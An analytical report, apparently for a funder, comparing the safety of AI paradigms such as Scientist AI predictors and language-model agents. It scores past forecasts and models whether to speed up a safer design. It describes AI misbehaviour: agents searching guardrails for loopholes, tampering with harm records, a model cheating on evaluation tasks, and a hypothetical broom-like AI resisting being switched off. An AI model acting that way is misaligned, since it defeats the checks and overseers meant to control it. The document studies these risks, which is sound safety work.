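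Bengio and colleagues accept this, and say that the guarantee in their 2026 paper doesn't cover agents that people build around the predictor. Bengio plans to build some himself. In *Introducing LawZero*, he says he wants to find out whether a trustworthy predictor could be the basis for safe agents, as well as a guardrail for other people's agents.

He answers that the agency would be in code that people can read. A user who builds the loop has to write the goal down, and the same predictor can check whether each action would cause harm. This would improve on the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because nobody had written down a goal of breaking into a company. But someone with a copy of the predictor could delete the harm check and keep the loop. The design therefore addresses the risk that an AI acquires goals nobody chose, but does much less about people who choose bad goals.

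### Whether agents would do better

Even if the predictor is safe, companies might prefer agents that perform better. Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor doesn't have to be weaker, because the contextualised data contains everything an ordinary language model learns from, plus labels. With the same computing power, a predictor could in theory predict text just as well, though they haven't tested this. They also don't think science requires an agent. A system with several theories can look for the experiment whose result the theories disagree about most, such as a test of the dose checker in the hospital example.

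The predictor would have two disadvantages. The designers don't want to start from an existing language model, which may have absorbed human drives, so they would have to train one from scratch. The predictor also couldn't learn from the results of its own actions until the next training run, whereas companies improve their agents by rewarding results. Bengio and colleagues do suggest fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualised data as an experiment, to see whether the method makes it safer or more accurate. The foundation could fund that comparison for much less than the cost of a complete Scientist AI.

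A related objection is that the guardrail may make the untrusted agent unnecessary. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) points out that Bengio and colleagues admit a guardrail has to match the intelligence of the agent it checks. But the two may be good at different things. An agent with a lot of practice may write better software than a predictor, even if the predictor can recognise a dangerous patch. Companies have also already built the agents and would probably rather add a check than start again.

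The same paper proves that a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt sent to a more powerful AI. A filter that catches most of them would still be useful, unless someone is looking for the prompts it misses.

### Mistakes where they matter most

An agent under a guardrail may well look for exceptions, or may find them without trying. If the hospital's predictor overlooks the third theory, the other two share all the weight. The estimated risk then falls by a factor of about fourteen, from 0.0427 to 0.003, and the guardrail allows the patch.

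The 2024 paper lists this among its open problems, and raises the question of how to make sure that an agent hasn't learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator. The 2026 paper proves that confident mistakes become rare as training continues, if the predictor's answers converge as assumed. But the proof only shows that they are rare among the questions people typically ask, and a capable planner asks unusual ones. If a guardrail wrongly approves 1% of harmful plans and an agent tries a hundred independent ones, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through.

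Bengio and colleagues recommend setting cautious thresholds, having the predictor refuse to answer when it is very uncertain, and using more computing power. They claim that more computing power makes Scientist AI safer, whereas it tends to make current systems more deceptive. Extra computing power brings the answers closer to the ideal average, but that average still depends on the data, and a cautious threshold won't catch an error as large as the one in the hospital example.

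Safeguards beyond a single predictor would help. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one layer among several, with partly independent checks and verification around it. A company could also limit how many alternatives an agent may submit after a refusal and have people review the refusals.

### Answers that change the world

A predictor that can only answer questions still affects the world, because people act on its answers. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) made this point about a question-answering AI in a perfectly sealed box, and pessimistically assumed that the AI wanted to escape. One of its proposals was to let the AI choose only from a short list of answers that people already believed to be safe. Scientist AI is supposed to have no wish to escape, but acting on its forecasts can still cause harm.

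Suppose depositors will empty a bank if a respected forecast puts its chance of failure above 50%. A forecast of 5% keeps them calm, and the bank then has a 5% chance of failing, while a forecast of 90% starts a run that raises the chance to 90%. Either forecast would be accurate once public, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the predictor should give.

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested predicting what would happen in an imaginary world where the AI didn't exist or had no influence. This removes the incentive to manipulate, but it may give the wrong answer about the actual world. In 2026 they instead treat publishing a forecast q as an action and require

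q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

so that the forecast remains correct after people react to it. If several values satisfy the equation, the surrounding code chooses among them by rules that people have written down and can audit, perhaps preferring the one that leads to less harm. If none does, the code picks the one that misses by least. Choosing the calm forecast over the panic is a preference about how the world should turn out, so this is a place where goals enter the system, though in plain view.

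*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests that a guardrail should use a range of harm probabilities when there is no single right value. The guardrail would compare the top of the range with the threshold, and could approve, refuse or defer.

### Writing down what counts as harm

All of these designs need someone to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues think this is routine for some narrow systems, such as a robot that must not collide with anything. It is much harder for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because whether advice proves harmful depends on facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. The highest level of specification that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, which would cover everything people want in all contexts, is more of an ideal than a research plan.

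Bengio and colleagues would state the harm in ordinary language and let the predictor weigh the possible readings. If one plausible reading of "injures a patient" includes a delayed diagnosis, an action that delays diagnoses will raise the estimated risk even if other readings don't count it, so ambiguity leads to more caution. They add that the definition doesn't have to be perfect, because nobody trains the predictor to optimise it. This holds for the predictor, but less so for an agent behind the guardrail, which benefits from finding harmful actions that the definition permits.

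Records of harm are another problem. One theory might predict when patients come to harm, and another when the hospital's system records that they did. As long as the system works, both predict the same data, so no amount of evidence can tell them apart. An agent that tampered with the records would look safe under the second theory. The pessimistic rule in the 2024 paper would probably retain both theories, and if people count tampering itself as harm, the rule could then block the first attempt.

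The guardrail must also account for the harm of doing nothing. If the unpatched server has a 10% chance of failing and injuring someone, a 1% threshold blocks a patch that would reduce the risk to 4.27%. The rule in the 2026 paper, which compares releasing an answer with withholding it, would let the patch through. But Bengio and colleagues designed it for cases where withholding is the cautious choice, and say that other cases need separate analysis. Such cases are common in hospitals, power grids and air traffic control.

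## How past predictions about the safer paradigm turned out

Nobody has built a powerful system in three of the four paradigms, so the arguments about them are predictions. People who worry about advanced AI have made similar predictions for decades, and some are old enough to check.

A fairer way to judge an old forecast is to quote it exactly, since a loose paraphrase can make it sound foolish or brilliant, then note its date, decide what would have counted for or against it, and look at what happened. If the forecast failed, it also helps to ask whether the forecaster misjudged which paradigm would lead, how it would behave, or what companies would do to it once it made money. Forecasts that compare machines nobody has built can't be scored yet.

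### Decision trees and neural networks

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011), Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who co-founded the early AI risk institute now called MIRI, imagined a bank that uses machine learning to screen mortgage applications. The algorithm never sees an applicant's race, but the approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. They wrote that if the algorithm is a complicated neural network, it may be "nearly impossible to understand why, or even how" this happens. If it is a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions, an auditor might discover that it relies on the addresses of people who used to live in poor areas.

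This forecast would have failed if auditors had learned to read large neural networks about as easily as decision trees. They can now read some of what happens inside. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how one of their language models wrote a rhyming couplet and found that it chose the rhyme word before starting the line. But they got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations captured only part of the computation. Google DeepMind researchers also reported that month that a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity could recognise harmful requests very reliably. Such a classifier finds what researchers already know to look for, so it would help the bank's auditor only if she already suspected the addresses. Because of these limits, the Frontier Model Forum still prefers models that reason in writing.

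Bostrom and Yudkowsky were therefore right about neural networks. Their comparison was still a poor guide to what to build, because the readable methods couldn't do most of what people wanted from AI. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) noted that the most powerful methods tended to be the least transparent. It suggested that people could "invest disproportionately in transparent AI methods", and in techniques for making opaque methods easier to read. A foundation that took the first suggestion in 2013 would have backed logic-based systems and decision trees, which language models have since far surpassed. The second suggestion has held up much better, because it applied to whichever opaque method became dominant.

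MIRI also doubted that the ranking would hold at larger scales. A program with 200 logical rules may be easier to understand than a Bayesian network, a web of linked probabilities, with 200 nodes. With 100,000 of each, it is less clear which is easier to understand, and people can at least query the Bayesian network for the probability of something. People can question a language model too, although Anthropic's experiment with hints showed that its account of itself isn't reliable. Neither of these early discussions anticipated neural networks that work through problems in English, which has been the most useful kind of transparency so far.

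### The broom in the workshop

Forecasters also expected a powerful AI to take its instructions literally. In his 2017 talk *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, MIRI's director Nate Soares illustrated this with a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron.

Soares imagined that the broom runs a program that scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, and looks for actions with a high expected score. If the cauldron is already full with a probability of 99.9%, and fetching a hundred more buckets would raise this to 99.99%, perhaps because of a possible leak, the broom gains 0.0009 in expected score by fetching them. Mickey would have scored a flooded workshop at −10, but he left floods out of the program. He can't easily stop the broom either, because being switched off would lower its expected score. Soares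 called the scene "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, pointed out that GPT-4 generally did what people meant, whereas this forecast would look accurate if ordinary instructions to AI systems often led to serious unintended harm. GPT-4 could also tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, in text that anyone could check. Barnett argued that MIRI had treated building a system that could do this as a hard problem in itself. In 2016, for example, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Barnett concluded that MIRI's researchers should now expect alignment to be easier than they had thought.

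Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting it to want those things. Because human values are complicated, they are harder to put into an AI's preferences, but an AI can predict them well without sharing them. He compared better predictions to better ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which are nice to have but don't address the main problem. Barnett answered that he had explicitly denied attributing to MIRI the view that a superintelligence would have trouble with such predictions. He was claiming that MIRI had expected two difficulties, writing down a good objective and getting an AI to care about it, and that GPT-4 had made the first look easier.

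Other people tried to work out what GPT-4 had made easier. One commenter argued that a program could also phone a random person and ask what was good, and that nobody thinks this would help with alignment. Another replied that a stranger would be slow and lack context, whereas a language model can apply its understanding of human values to each decision as part of the same system. Soares thought that answering moral questions well was not enough, because an objective has to hold up when a much more powerful system optimises for it. He thought that even thoughtful people can't directly write down such an objective.

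The broom example was mostly wrong as a prediction about how people would use AI. A year after his post, Barnett narrowed his point to the claim that language models usually don't push a user's request to a literal extreme, which is hard to dispute. The forecasters had mainly misjudged which paradigm companies would build. As Barnett recalls it, many people writing about AI safety around 2015 expected programmers to give a general AI a formal goal, perhaps in Python or C++. The broom is an agent of this kind, with an explicit utility function, but companies built systems that had learned from human writing what people usually mean.

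The problem has partly returned in training, because a model can pass the tests that companies use as rewards while defeating their purpose. GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on METR's tasks, presumably could have explained that the testers wanted it to solve the problems. This is some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that a system can understand what people want without wanting it. But cheating on a coding task is far less serious than the catastrophe he warns of, and nobody has a system powerful enough to test his larger claim.

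### The order in which abilities arrived

The broom story also relied on the assumption that AI would learn to understand instructions just before it became too powerful to control, leaving nobody time to use its understanding to make it safer. In 2010 Yudkowsky approvingly quoted a remark to that effect, that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Barnett suspects that this view is partly why MIRI thought objectives would be so hard to specify.

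Yudkowsky was agreeing with a catchy line, so it would be harsh to treat his agreement as a careful forecast. But he did hold the expectation behind it, and it was wrong. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at general science. He said this had changed some of their models of AI.

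MIRI wasn't alone in looking elsewhere. In the mid-2010s, DeepMind's programs learned to play Atari games from the screen and beat one of the world's best Go players. To many researchers, reinforcement learning in games and simulated worlds looked like the most promising route to general AI, though this expectation was too vague to score easily. Language models took the lead instead, because they could draw on so much human writing. Companies have since used more and more reinforcement learning to improve them, so the people who expected the method to matter were right about that, even though they were wrong about the starting point.

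### A ranking nobody can check yet

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) is the paper closest to the foundation's question. It compares the safety of three possible routes to human-level AI: a system that programmers design from scratch, a system loosely based on the brain, and an emulation of a particular person. Eth drew safety as a J-shaped curve against similarity to the human brain. In Eth's view, a designed system is hard to align, a brain-like one is harder because its workings are messier, and an emulation is safest because it starts with a person's compassion and other values.

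Eth reports that Bostrom also ranked brain-like AI last in 2014. The two disagreed about the other routes. Bostrom seemed to prefer designed AI because people would eventually face the dangerous transition to it even if emulations came first. Eth thought emulations could make that transition safer, since they would think faster than humans and could be copies of especially able and ethical people.

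Somebody would have to build at least two of the three to score this ranking. Byrnes also considers brain-like AI more dangerous than language models, but that doesn't help much because he reaches his view by argument too. One of Eth's assumptions is easier to check. He asked how anyone would explicitly specify values like fairness and happiness for a designed system, and called it "a Herculean task". He also mentioned that an AI could instead learn values by observing people and then improve through their feedback, which is roughly how companies went on to train chatbots. Eth worried that people couldn't produce enough data and feedback, and suggested that fast-thinking emulations might help. He didn't discuss language models, which could start from the enormous amount that people had already written. They work quite differently from a brain but have learned a great deal about human values,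 so they have no obvious place on his curve.

### Services and agents

Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, doubted that general AI had to be an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he criticised the habit of picturing superintelligence as a single rational mind pursuing a goal. He argued that AI systems come out of research and development, which is a collection of tasks that AI can learn to do. Automating those tasks would make technology improve faster and faster, and eventually AI services could do anything people wanted. He called this comprehensive AI services, and his slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), describe it as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive".

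In Drexler's view, customers could buy an agent if they wanted one, but agents are "a class of service-providing products, rather than a natural or necessary engine ..." (quoted in EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*). Shah (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a summary of Drexler's report, gives translation and medical diagnosis as examples of the bounded tasks AI services would do. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review Reframing Superintelligence* imagined a superintelligent version of Google Translate that handles hundreds of languages and complicated puns but doesn't want to take over the world, or even to get better at translating.

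Drexler predicted that the strongest AI would come as many specialised systems, with agents as an optional extra. He was wrong about specialisation, because a single language model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions. His forecast was better on how companies would organise AI. They sell access to their models as a service and run many copies on separate tasks, and a language model translating a letter does not pursue world domination, as Drexler expected. Four years after his report, he thought his general picture still fitted quite well, though language models had turned out very different from anything he had anticipated.

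Drexler's picture of AI as separate services fits less well now that companies deploy their best models as agents. One LessWrong commenter suggested this was likely because, although separate services might do everything the economy needs, a person who wants more money would rather have an agent that earns it with hardly any supervision. Drexler's services may well be the safer design, but he seems to have underestimated how much people would pay to have an agent do the whole job.

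### Language models as harmless tools

Some people expected language models themselves to remain fairly harmless. Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, wrote that developers could make the models a thousand times larger without turning them into agents, provided the training method stayed the same. He thought the models were safe because they couldn't plot, and that this limitation would also keep them from doing anything revolutionary. Companies wanted revolutionary systems, so he predicted they would remove the limitation, which would also remove the safety.

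He also described how this might go unnoticed. An engineer correctly concludes that language models are safe. Later she finds a small change that makes them much more capable. She still thinks of the result as a language model and doesn't realise that her reasons for calling it safe no longer apply.

Nobody can test the claim about scaling, because companies didn't keep the 2023 training setup. The prediction about companies came true within two years, by which time they were training models on outcomes at large scale. Ruthenis had expected them to switch to another approach, but they mostly added new training to the same kind of model. He also feared that the new systems would hide their intentions perfectly until they could win, but Sol, at least, cheated fairly openly.

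A commenter on the post objected that language models might become very useful while still doing all their serious planning in readable text. He gave about a 15% chance that AI would automate research and development this way, and another commenter thought the chance was much higher. The question is still open, but Astra's unusual strength at reasoning without writing makes this outcome less likely. Christiano expected language model agents to be very useful before they started serious reward hacking, but this prediction failed after companies changed how they trained the models.

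### The score

| Forecast | Source | Result by late 2026 | Main mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will understand English only shortly before it can control the world | Yudkowsky, 2010 | Wrong | Which paradigm would lead |
| Neural networks will be much harder to inspect than decision trees | Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011 | Right | None, but decision trees didn't lead |
| A capable AI will follow its instructions to a literal extreme | Soares, 2017 | Mostly wrong | Which paradigm would lead |
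| Brain-like AI is less safe than designed AI or emulation | Eth, 2017 | Not yet testable | Not yet known |
| General AI will be many services, with agents optional | Drexler, 2019 | Half right | Which paradigm would lead, and what companies would do with it |
| Language model agents will be very useful before they cheat seriously | Christiano, 2023 | Wrong | What companies would do with the paradigm |
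| Companies will remove the limits that keep language models safe | Ruthenis, 2023 | Right | Expected a new approach instead of new training |

Of the six forecasts that can be scored, two were right, one was half right and three were wrong or mostly wrong. This is weak evidence of how often such forecasts succeed. Even if the six were a random sample, two successes would be compatible with a true success rate between about 13% and 66%. This 90% interval assumes that every rate was equally likely beforehand. Counting Drexler's forecast as a success changes the interval to between 23% and 77%.

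The sample is also far from random, because nearly all of these forecasts come from a small circle of people who read and argued with each other. People remember the forecasts partly because of those arguments, so duller predictions that came true may have been forgotten. The rise of language models accounts for both the 2010 and the 2017 mistakes, so the failures aren't independent. The scores also depend on interpretation. Yudkowsky would presumably reject the verdict on the broom, because he thinks the argument was about what an AI wants.

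The kinds of mistake are more informative than the error rate. In each failure, forecasters mainly misjudged which systems companies would build and how they would train them, rather than how a paradigm would behave if built as described. A literal-minded planner probably would flood the workshop, and an agent made of readable steps that people had approved might well have cheated less. Companies' choices depend on money as much as on computer science.

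This matters most for the foundation's third applicant. Bengio's arguments that a predictor would not develop goals concern the system's behaviour, and nothing in this record counts strongly against them. But a few lines of code can turn the predictor into an agent, and the record gives no reason to expect that companies would leave that code out if customers would pay for an agent.

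## How a safety ranking becomes a reason to act

Suppose the foundation concludes from these arguments that one paradigm is safer than the one likely to arrive first. It still doesn't know whether to spend its fifty million dollars, because the grant might only slightly raise the chance that the safer paradigm comes first, and it might also bring advanced AI forward and leave everyone less time to prepare. A simple model with invented numbers shows how these effects compare.

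### The model

Let p be the chance that the safer paradigm arrives first, s the risk of catastrophe if it does, and r the risk if the riskier one does. The total risk is

R = p · s + (1 − p) · r

Raising p by Δp lowers this risk by Δp · (r − s). Suppose the grant also brings advanced AI forward by t years, and each lost year adds c to the risk. The grant then helps only if

Δp · (r − s) > c · t

If s = 0.15, r = 0.30 and c = 0.01, a grant that raises p by 0.02 and brings advanced AI half a year closer has a benefit of 0.02 × 0.15 = 0.003 and a harm of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The grant does more harm than good, even though the foundation ranked the paradigms correctly and the money made the safer one more likely. To break even, p would have to rise by 0.005 / 0.15, or about 0.033.

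The condition doesn't depend on the starting value of p, so an unlikely architecture can be as good a target as a likely one, provided the money changes its chances as much.

The half year is an average over all possible outcomes, so it is a larger advance than it seems. Research that speeds up only the safer design brings advanced AI forward only if that design wins. Suppose the grant raises the design's chance of winning from 10% to 12%, and advanced AI arrives two years sooner whenever it wins. The average advance is then 0.24 years, the resulting harm is 0.0024, and the grant does slightly more good than harm. An average of half a year would require an advance of about four years in those cases, or else capability spillover, in which other developers use the results to make their own systems more powerful. The foundation should therefore ask each applicant what a language model company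 could do with its findings.

The ranking might also be backwards. If there is a 40% chance that the supposedly safer paradigm is the riskier one, with the two risks swapped, the expected gap between them shrinks from 0.15 to 0.6 × 0.15 − 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.03. With the original half-year advance, p then has to rise by about 0.17 to break even.

| Chance that the ranking is reversed | Expected gap in risk | Rise in p needed to break even |
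|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.15 | 0.033 |
| 20% | 0.09 | 0.056 |
| 30% | 0.06 | 0.083 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 0.167 |
| 45% | 0.015 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0 | No rise is enough |

Few grants could raise p by 0.17. A funder who is only 60% sure of a ranking has a reason to prefer one paradigm, but usually not to speed it up.

Past forecasters' mistakes were mostly about what companies would build and how they would train it, and the model can represent this kind of mistake. Suppose there is an even chance that companies will turn a goal-free predictor into an agent as risky as the rival design. The ranking of the original designs is still correct, but the expected gap falls to 0.075 and the break-even rise doubles to about 0.067.

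### What a year is worth

People disagree about c, the net risk added by losing a year, even more than they disagree about the paradigms. It equals the amount by which another year of safety work would lower the risk from AI, minus the risk of some other disaster during that year. Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century. On that estimate, c = 0.01 means that a year of work lowers the risk from AI by 1.1 percentage points. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, expects the benefits of delay to easily exceed this background risk for at least a few years, though maybe not for decades. He also warns that the background risk may rise during a delay, for example if AI makes biological weapons easier to produce.

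*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) separates risks that build up every year from the one-off risk of inventing something dangerous. AI is probably the largest one-off risk, so an extra year of delay could lower total risk even if other technologies kept advancing. A delay of centuries probably wouldn't lower it, because people would invent other dangerous things first.

Other estimates are much higher or much lower than 0.01. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the 18 months between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. It uses the judgements of the AI Futures Project, which puts the risk of catastrophe at 75% if companies go at full speed and 40% if they pause for a year at the start and give safety the usual share of computing power. If losing a year adds 0.35 to the risk,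 losing half a year adds more than the whole 0.15 gap between the two paradigms, and no change in p could make up for it. In July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Bostrom (2026) asks what would be best for people who are already alive, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and a safe superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. If a year of delay lowers the risk from AI by less than that, delay causes more deaths than it prevents, and c is negative. The starting risk matters little in this argument, because waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is falling quickly. Carlsmith objects that the argument leaves out future generations. For someone who accepts Bostrom's argument, a grant that brought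 advanced AI forward could be worth making even if it did not change which paradigm came first.

Gan's model also shows how c could be negative for someone who cares only about losing control of AI. Each step to a stronger AI model adds risk, and so does each month that people spend running models that are already dangerous. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, so it increases the total risk if safety research achieves nothing in the meantime. In that case, the rules in Gan's scenario that reserve computing power for customers and safety research raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

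A funder's view of c therefore depends largely on how productive safety research will be, which nobody has measured. It also depends on when the lost time would fall, since a month in 2026 may not be worth the same as a month just before systems become dangerous.

### Easy gains and regained time

Christiano guessed that speeding up language model agents by a day would slow later progress by half a day. He based this on companies' spending in 2023, when they put billions of dollars into training models and, he supposed, perhaps only millions into the programs that turned them into agents. If that imbalance lasted, somebody would eventually spend a little more on agents and overall performance would jump. Early work on agents would use up the easy gains while models were still weak, leaving fewer for later and slowing progress then. He called the unused gains an overhang.

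He also thought a day later was worth about twice as much as a day now, because researchers would have dangerous behaviour to study in the laboratory and governments would take the problem more seriously. If w is the fraction of a day returned and v is how much more a later day is worth, the net effect of one day's acceleration, in present days, is

v · w − 1 = 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0

The two effects cancel. Christiano was sympathetic to values of w from 0 to 0.9, and across that range the result goes from a loss of one day to a gain equivalent to 0.8 days. The result also depends on v. He thought a later day might often be worth much more than two, and if it were worth four, acceleration would break even at w = 0.25.

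This changes the added risk in the earlier model from c · t to c · t · (1 − v · w). If Christiano's central guesses applied to the foundation's grant, the added risk of 0.005 would disappear and the grant would lower total risk by 0.003. If only a quarter of the time were recovered, the added risk would be 0.0025 and the grant would barely be worth making.

But the guesses don't apply to every paradigm. Christiano pointed out that the return has to average zero across all kinds of progress, because speeding up everything by a day would bring advanced AI exactly one day closer. Thinly funded areas should return more than average and crowded ones less, and he thought better and more plentiful chips had a strongly negative return. Language model agents were thinly funded in 2023, but companies now deploy them as their main products, so by his reasoning most of that easy gain has probably gone.

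Doing research early recovers time later only if other people would otherwise have done the same work in a later period, and that period goes more slowly because the work is already done. Low funding for brain-like AI therefore doesn't guarantee a large return. Byrnes expects superintelligence to follow the first impressive brain-like system after at most about thirty person-years of research. If he is right, there is hardly any later period to slow, and w is close to zero. If nobody else would ever do the work on Scientist AI, using up its easy gains early recovers no time.

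Gan's results also challenge the claim that later time is worth more. In that model, a year-long pause usually works best at the very beginning, because what researchers learn early protects every later model. Tripling the productivity of safety research over the 18 months doesn't change this. If half of the early knowledge goes stale instead, the best start moves to month 2, but waiting until then brings almost no benefit. Waiting clearly helps only under both assumptions, when the best start is month 9 and the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points instead of 44.8.

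These results don't necessarily contradict Christiano. Gan's analysis starts when AI can already automate software engineering and every month carries some danger. Christiano was comparing that kind of period with the years before it, when early knowledge had little to protect against. Both could be right if people should save time for the dangerous period and then use it near the start of that period. Bostrom also recommends delaying late. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly to the capability for general AI and pause briefly before fully deploying it, though he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

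The easy-gains argument never supported speeding up everything. Christiano thought the world would have been safer if it had somehow trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, on a larger number of worse computers, because scaling up further would then have been expensive and easier to regulate. By 2023 he expected acceleration in general to do more harm than good, because society was investing much more in adapting to AI and companies were already on course to scale up very quickly.

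### Rushing the safer path

Some people would accept advanced AI arriving earlier if that helped a safer paradigm pull ahead. They argue that developers follow whatever works best, so a safer paradigm in the lead will attract the engineers, investment and customers that would otherwise go to a riskier one. On this view, refusing to speed up the safer paradigm would let the riskier one dominate. In 2023, for example, someone might have argued that if language model agents built from readable steps became good enough soon enough, nobody would bother training agents in a more dangerous way.

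In the model, a rush helps by greatly increasing p, the safer paradigm's chance of arriving first. Suppose it raises p from 0.3 to 0.6 and brings advanced AI two years closer. The gain is 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 and the loss is 0.02, so rushing is worthwhile. But developers lose the two years whether or not anyone switches. If the chance that they switch is only one in four, the expected gain is about 0.011 and the rush does harm. Rushing is worthwhile only if that chance exceeds 44%. If developers build both paradigms, the model understates the danger, because it assumes that only one of them matters.

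For others to switch, the safer path has to compete on performance, because a company has little commercial reason to choose a safer AI paradigm that performs worse. Customers sometimes push an industry towards safety by themselves, and Nielsen gives the example of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Three crashed in its first year, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build much safer aircraft. That worked because the danger was immediate, obvious and borne by the people buying tickets. Markets do much worse when harm falls on third parties or takes a long time to appear, as harm from a loss of control over AI probably would.

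Christiano's preference for reinforcement learning with an overseer shows how awkward it is to turn a safety ranking into a reason to act, because he chose it partly for competitiveness. He wanted to use readable steps to get better results and then train the model on those results, but training it only to imitate them might leave it too weak to compete. Training it on the overseer's scores instead seemed about as safe to him, and he guessed it would cut the chance of being hopelessly uncompetitive by perhaps 30%. He presented better techniques as a way to reduce how much people have to give up for safety.

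The path also has to stay safe once companies adopt it. The case for the safety of language model agents became much weaker when companies began training them on outcomes. A rush makes such changes more likely because it gives competitors a stronger reason to drop whatever slows them down.

A more basic objection is that both paths may be too dangerous to rush. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds to the case for letting responsible developers lead. It argues that current techniques don't produce AIs that do what their operators intend, and that solving this would normally take a great deal of trial and error, which superintelligence doesn't allow. The same reasoning applies to choosing between paradigms. If the risks were 0.90 and 0.95, choosing the safer paradigm would reduce the risk by only 0.05,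 and someone who believed those estimates would probably put a very high value on extra time.

Christiano himself said he would "strongly discourage anyone from pursuing" the strategy, because capabilities researchers were already looking for the same improvements and a safety-minded person who joined them would change very little.

### Acting when people disagree

A funder who is unsure of the ranking can look for projects that help regardless of which paradigm is safer. In another invented example, the foundation can back language models, back predictors, or fund tests that work on any design. Each entry is the reduction in total risk, in thousandths.

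| Choice | If language models are safer | If predictors are safer | Average at 60% confidence in language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back language models | 6 | −6 | 1.2 |
| Back predictors | −6 | 6 | −1.2 |
| Fund tests for any design | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the foundation is 60% sure that language models are safer, the tests are its best choice. Once it is more than two-thirds sure, backing language models becomes better.

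A foundation could instead always choose the option that minimises its maximum regret, meaning the most it could lose by not choosing differently. Here it would always choose the tests, even if it were 95% sure, although backing language models would then remove 5.4 thousandths on average. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists minimising regret rather than maximising impact among the mistakes people make, along with treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

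Publishing evaluations of what AI systems can do comes fairly close to the tests in the table. Christiano made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing this information were five to ten times the harm from the acceleration it caused. One commenter was much less sure that language model agents were safe, but agreed with the policy because they accepted his separate argument that people need to understand what AI can do. Either argument was enough to support the policy. Researchers at MIRI would probably still object, but their disagreement is about whether publication speeds up AI, so it doesn't depend on which paradigm is safer.

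*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) models developers who race to build a technology and may skip safety precautions. Punishing unsafe developers by slowing them down can reduce unsafe behaviour, but too much punishment holds back innovation that turns out to be low-risk. When the level of risk is unknown at the start, rewarding safe developers looks like the better choice. For the foundation, this favours paying people to take precautions over hindering a design that might prove safer.

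Waiting is valuable only if the foundation could learn something in the meantime that changes its opinion. Suppose a grant would raise p by 0.2 at a cost of 0.005, and there is a 40% chance that the ranking is reversed. Acting now lowers risk by 0.001 on average. Suppose the foundation instead spends a year on research that will identify the safer paradigm correctly three times out of four, and makes the grant only if the research supports the ranking. Even if the delay halves the grant's effect, the average gain is 0.0025, two and a half times as much. But this gain depends on finding research that is accurate this often about systems that don't exist yet.

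Nielsen is tempted to give up long-range judgements and respond to problems as they become imminent or well understood, but he doesn't settle on that. He suggests studying which past technologies had surprising consequences and considering prediction markets for future risks. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) argues for a speed limit that adapts as evidence comes in, because slow scaling gives people time to learn whether a technology is dangerous and to reduce the harm if it is. The harm may also be harder to reduce once the technology is used on a large scale.

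Carlsmith similarly wants the world to have the ability to slow AI down before anyone knows whether it will be needed. He imagines restrictions that apply at each new level of capability and are lifted when developers meet a safety standard, rather than one long pause. The restrictions could also steer developers towards narrower or less agentic systems, though he expects this to give up more of AI's benefits than its supporters hope. A funder following this approach would pay for ways to measure and verify what companies are building before paying to speed up a favourite design.

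A funder who rushes a paradigm is also deciding for everyone who would have less time to prepare. An earlier arrival of dangerous AI can't be reversed, so the unilateralist's curse applies to such a grant as it does to publishing a dangerous result. If ten funders judge independently and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a rush would help, there is a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead.

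Funders who expect others to rush may also feel they have to rush. Carlsmith shows that this isn't always rational. Suppose a country faces a 50% risk of extinction if it races to superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does, but 10% if both go slowly. Racing makes sense if the rival is racing. If the rival is willing to wait, racing adds 40 points of risk, and a better chance of being in charge afterwards may well not justify that. A country that assumes its rival will race can therefore bring about the race it feared. The same could happen to two funders backing different paradigms, each hurrying because the other might.

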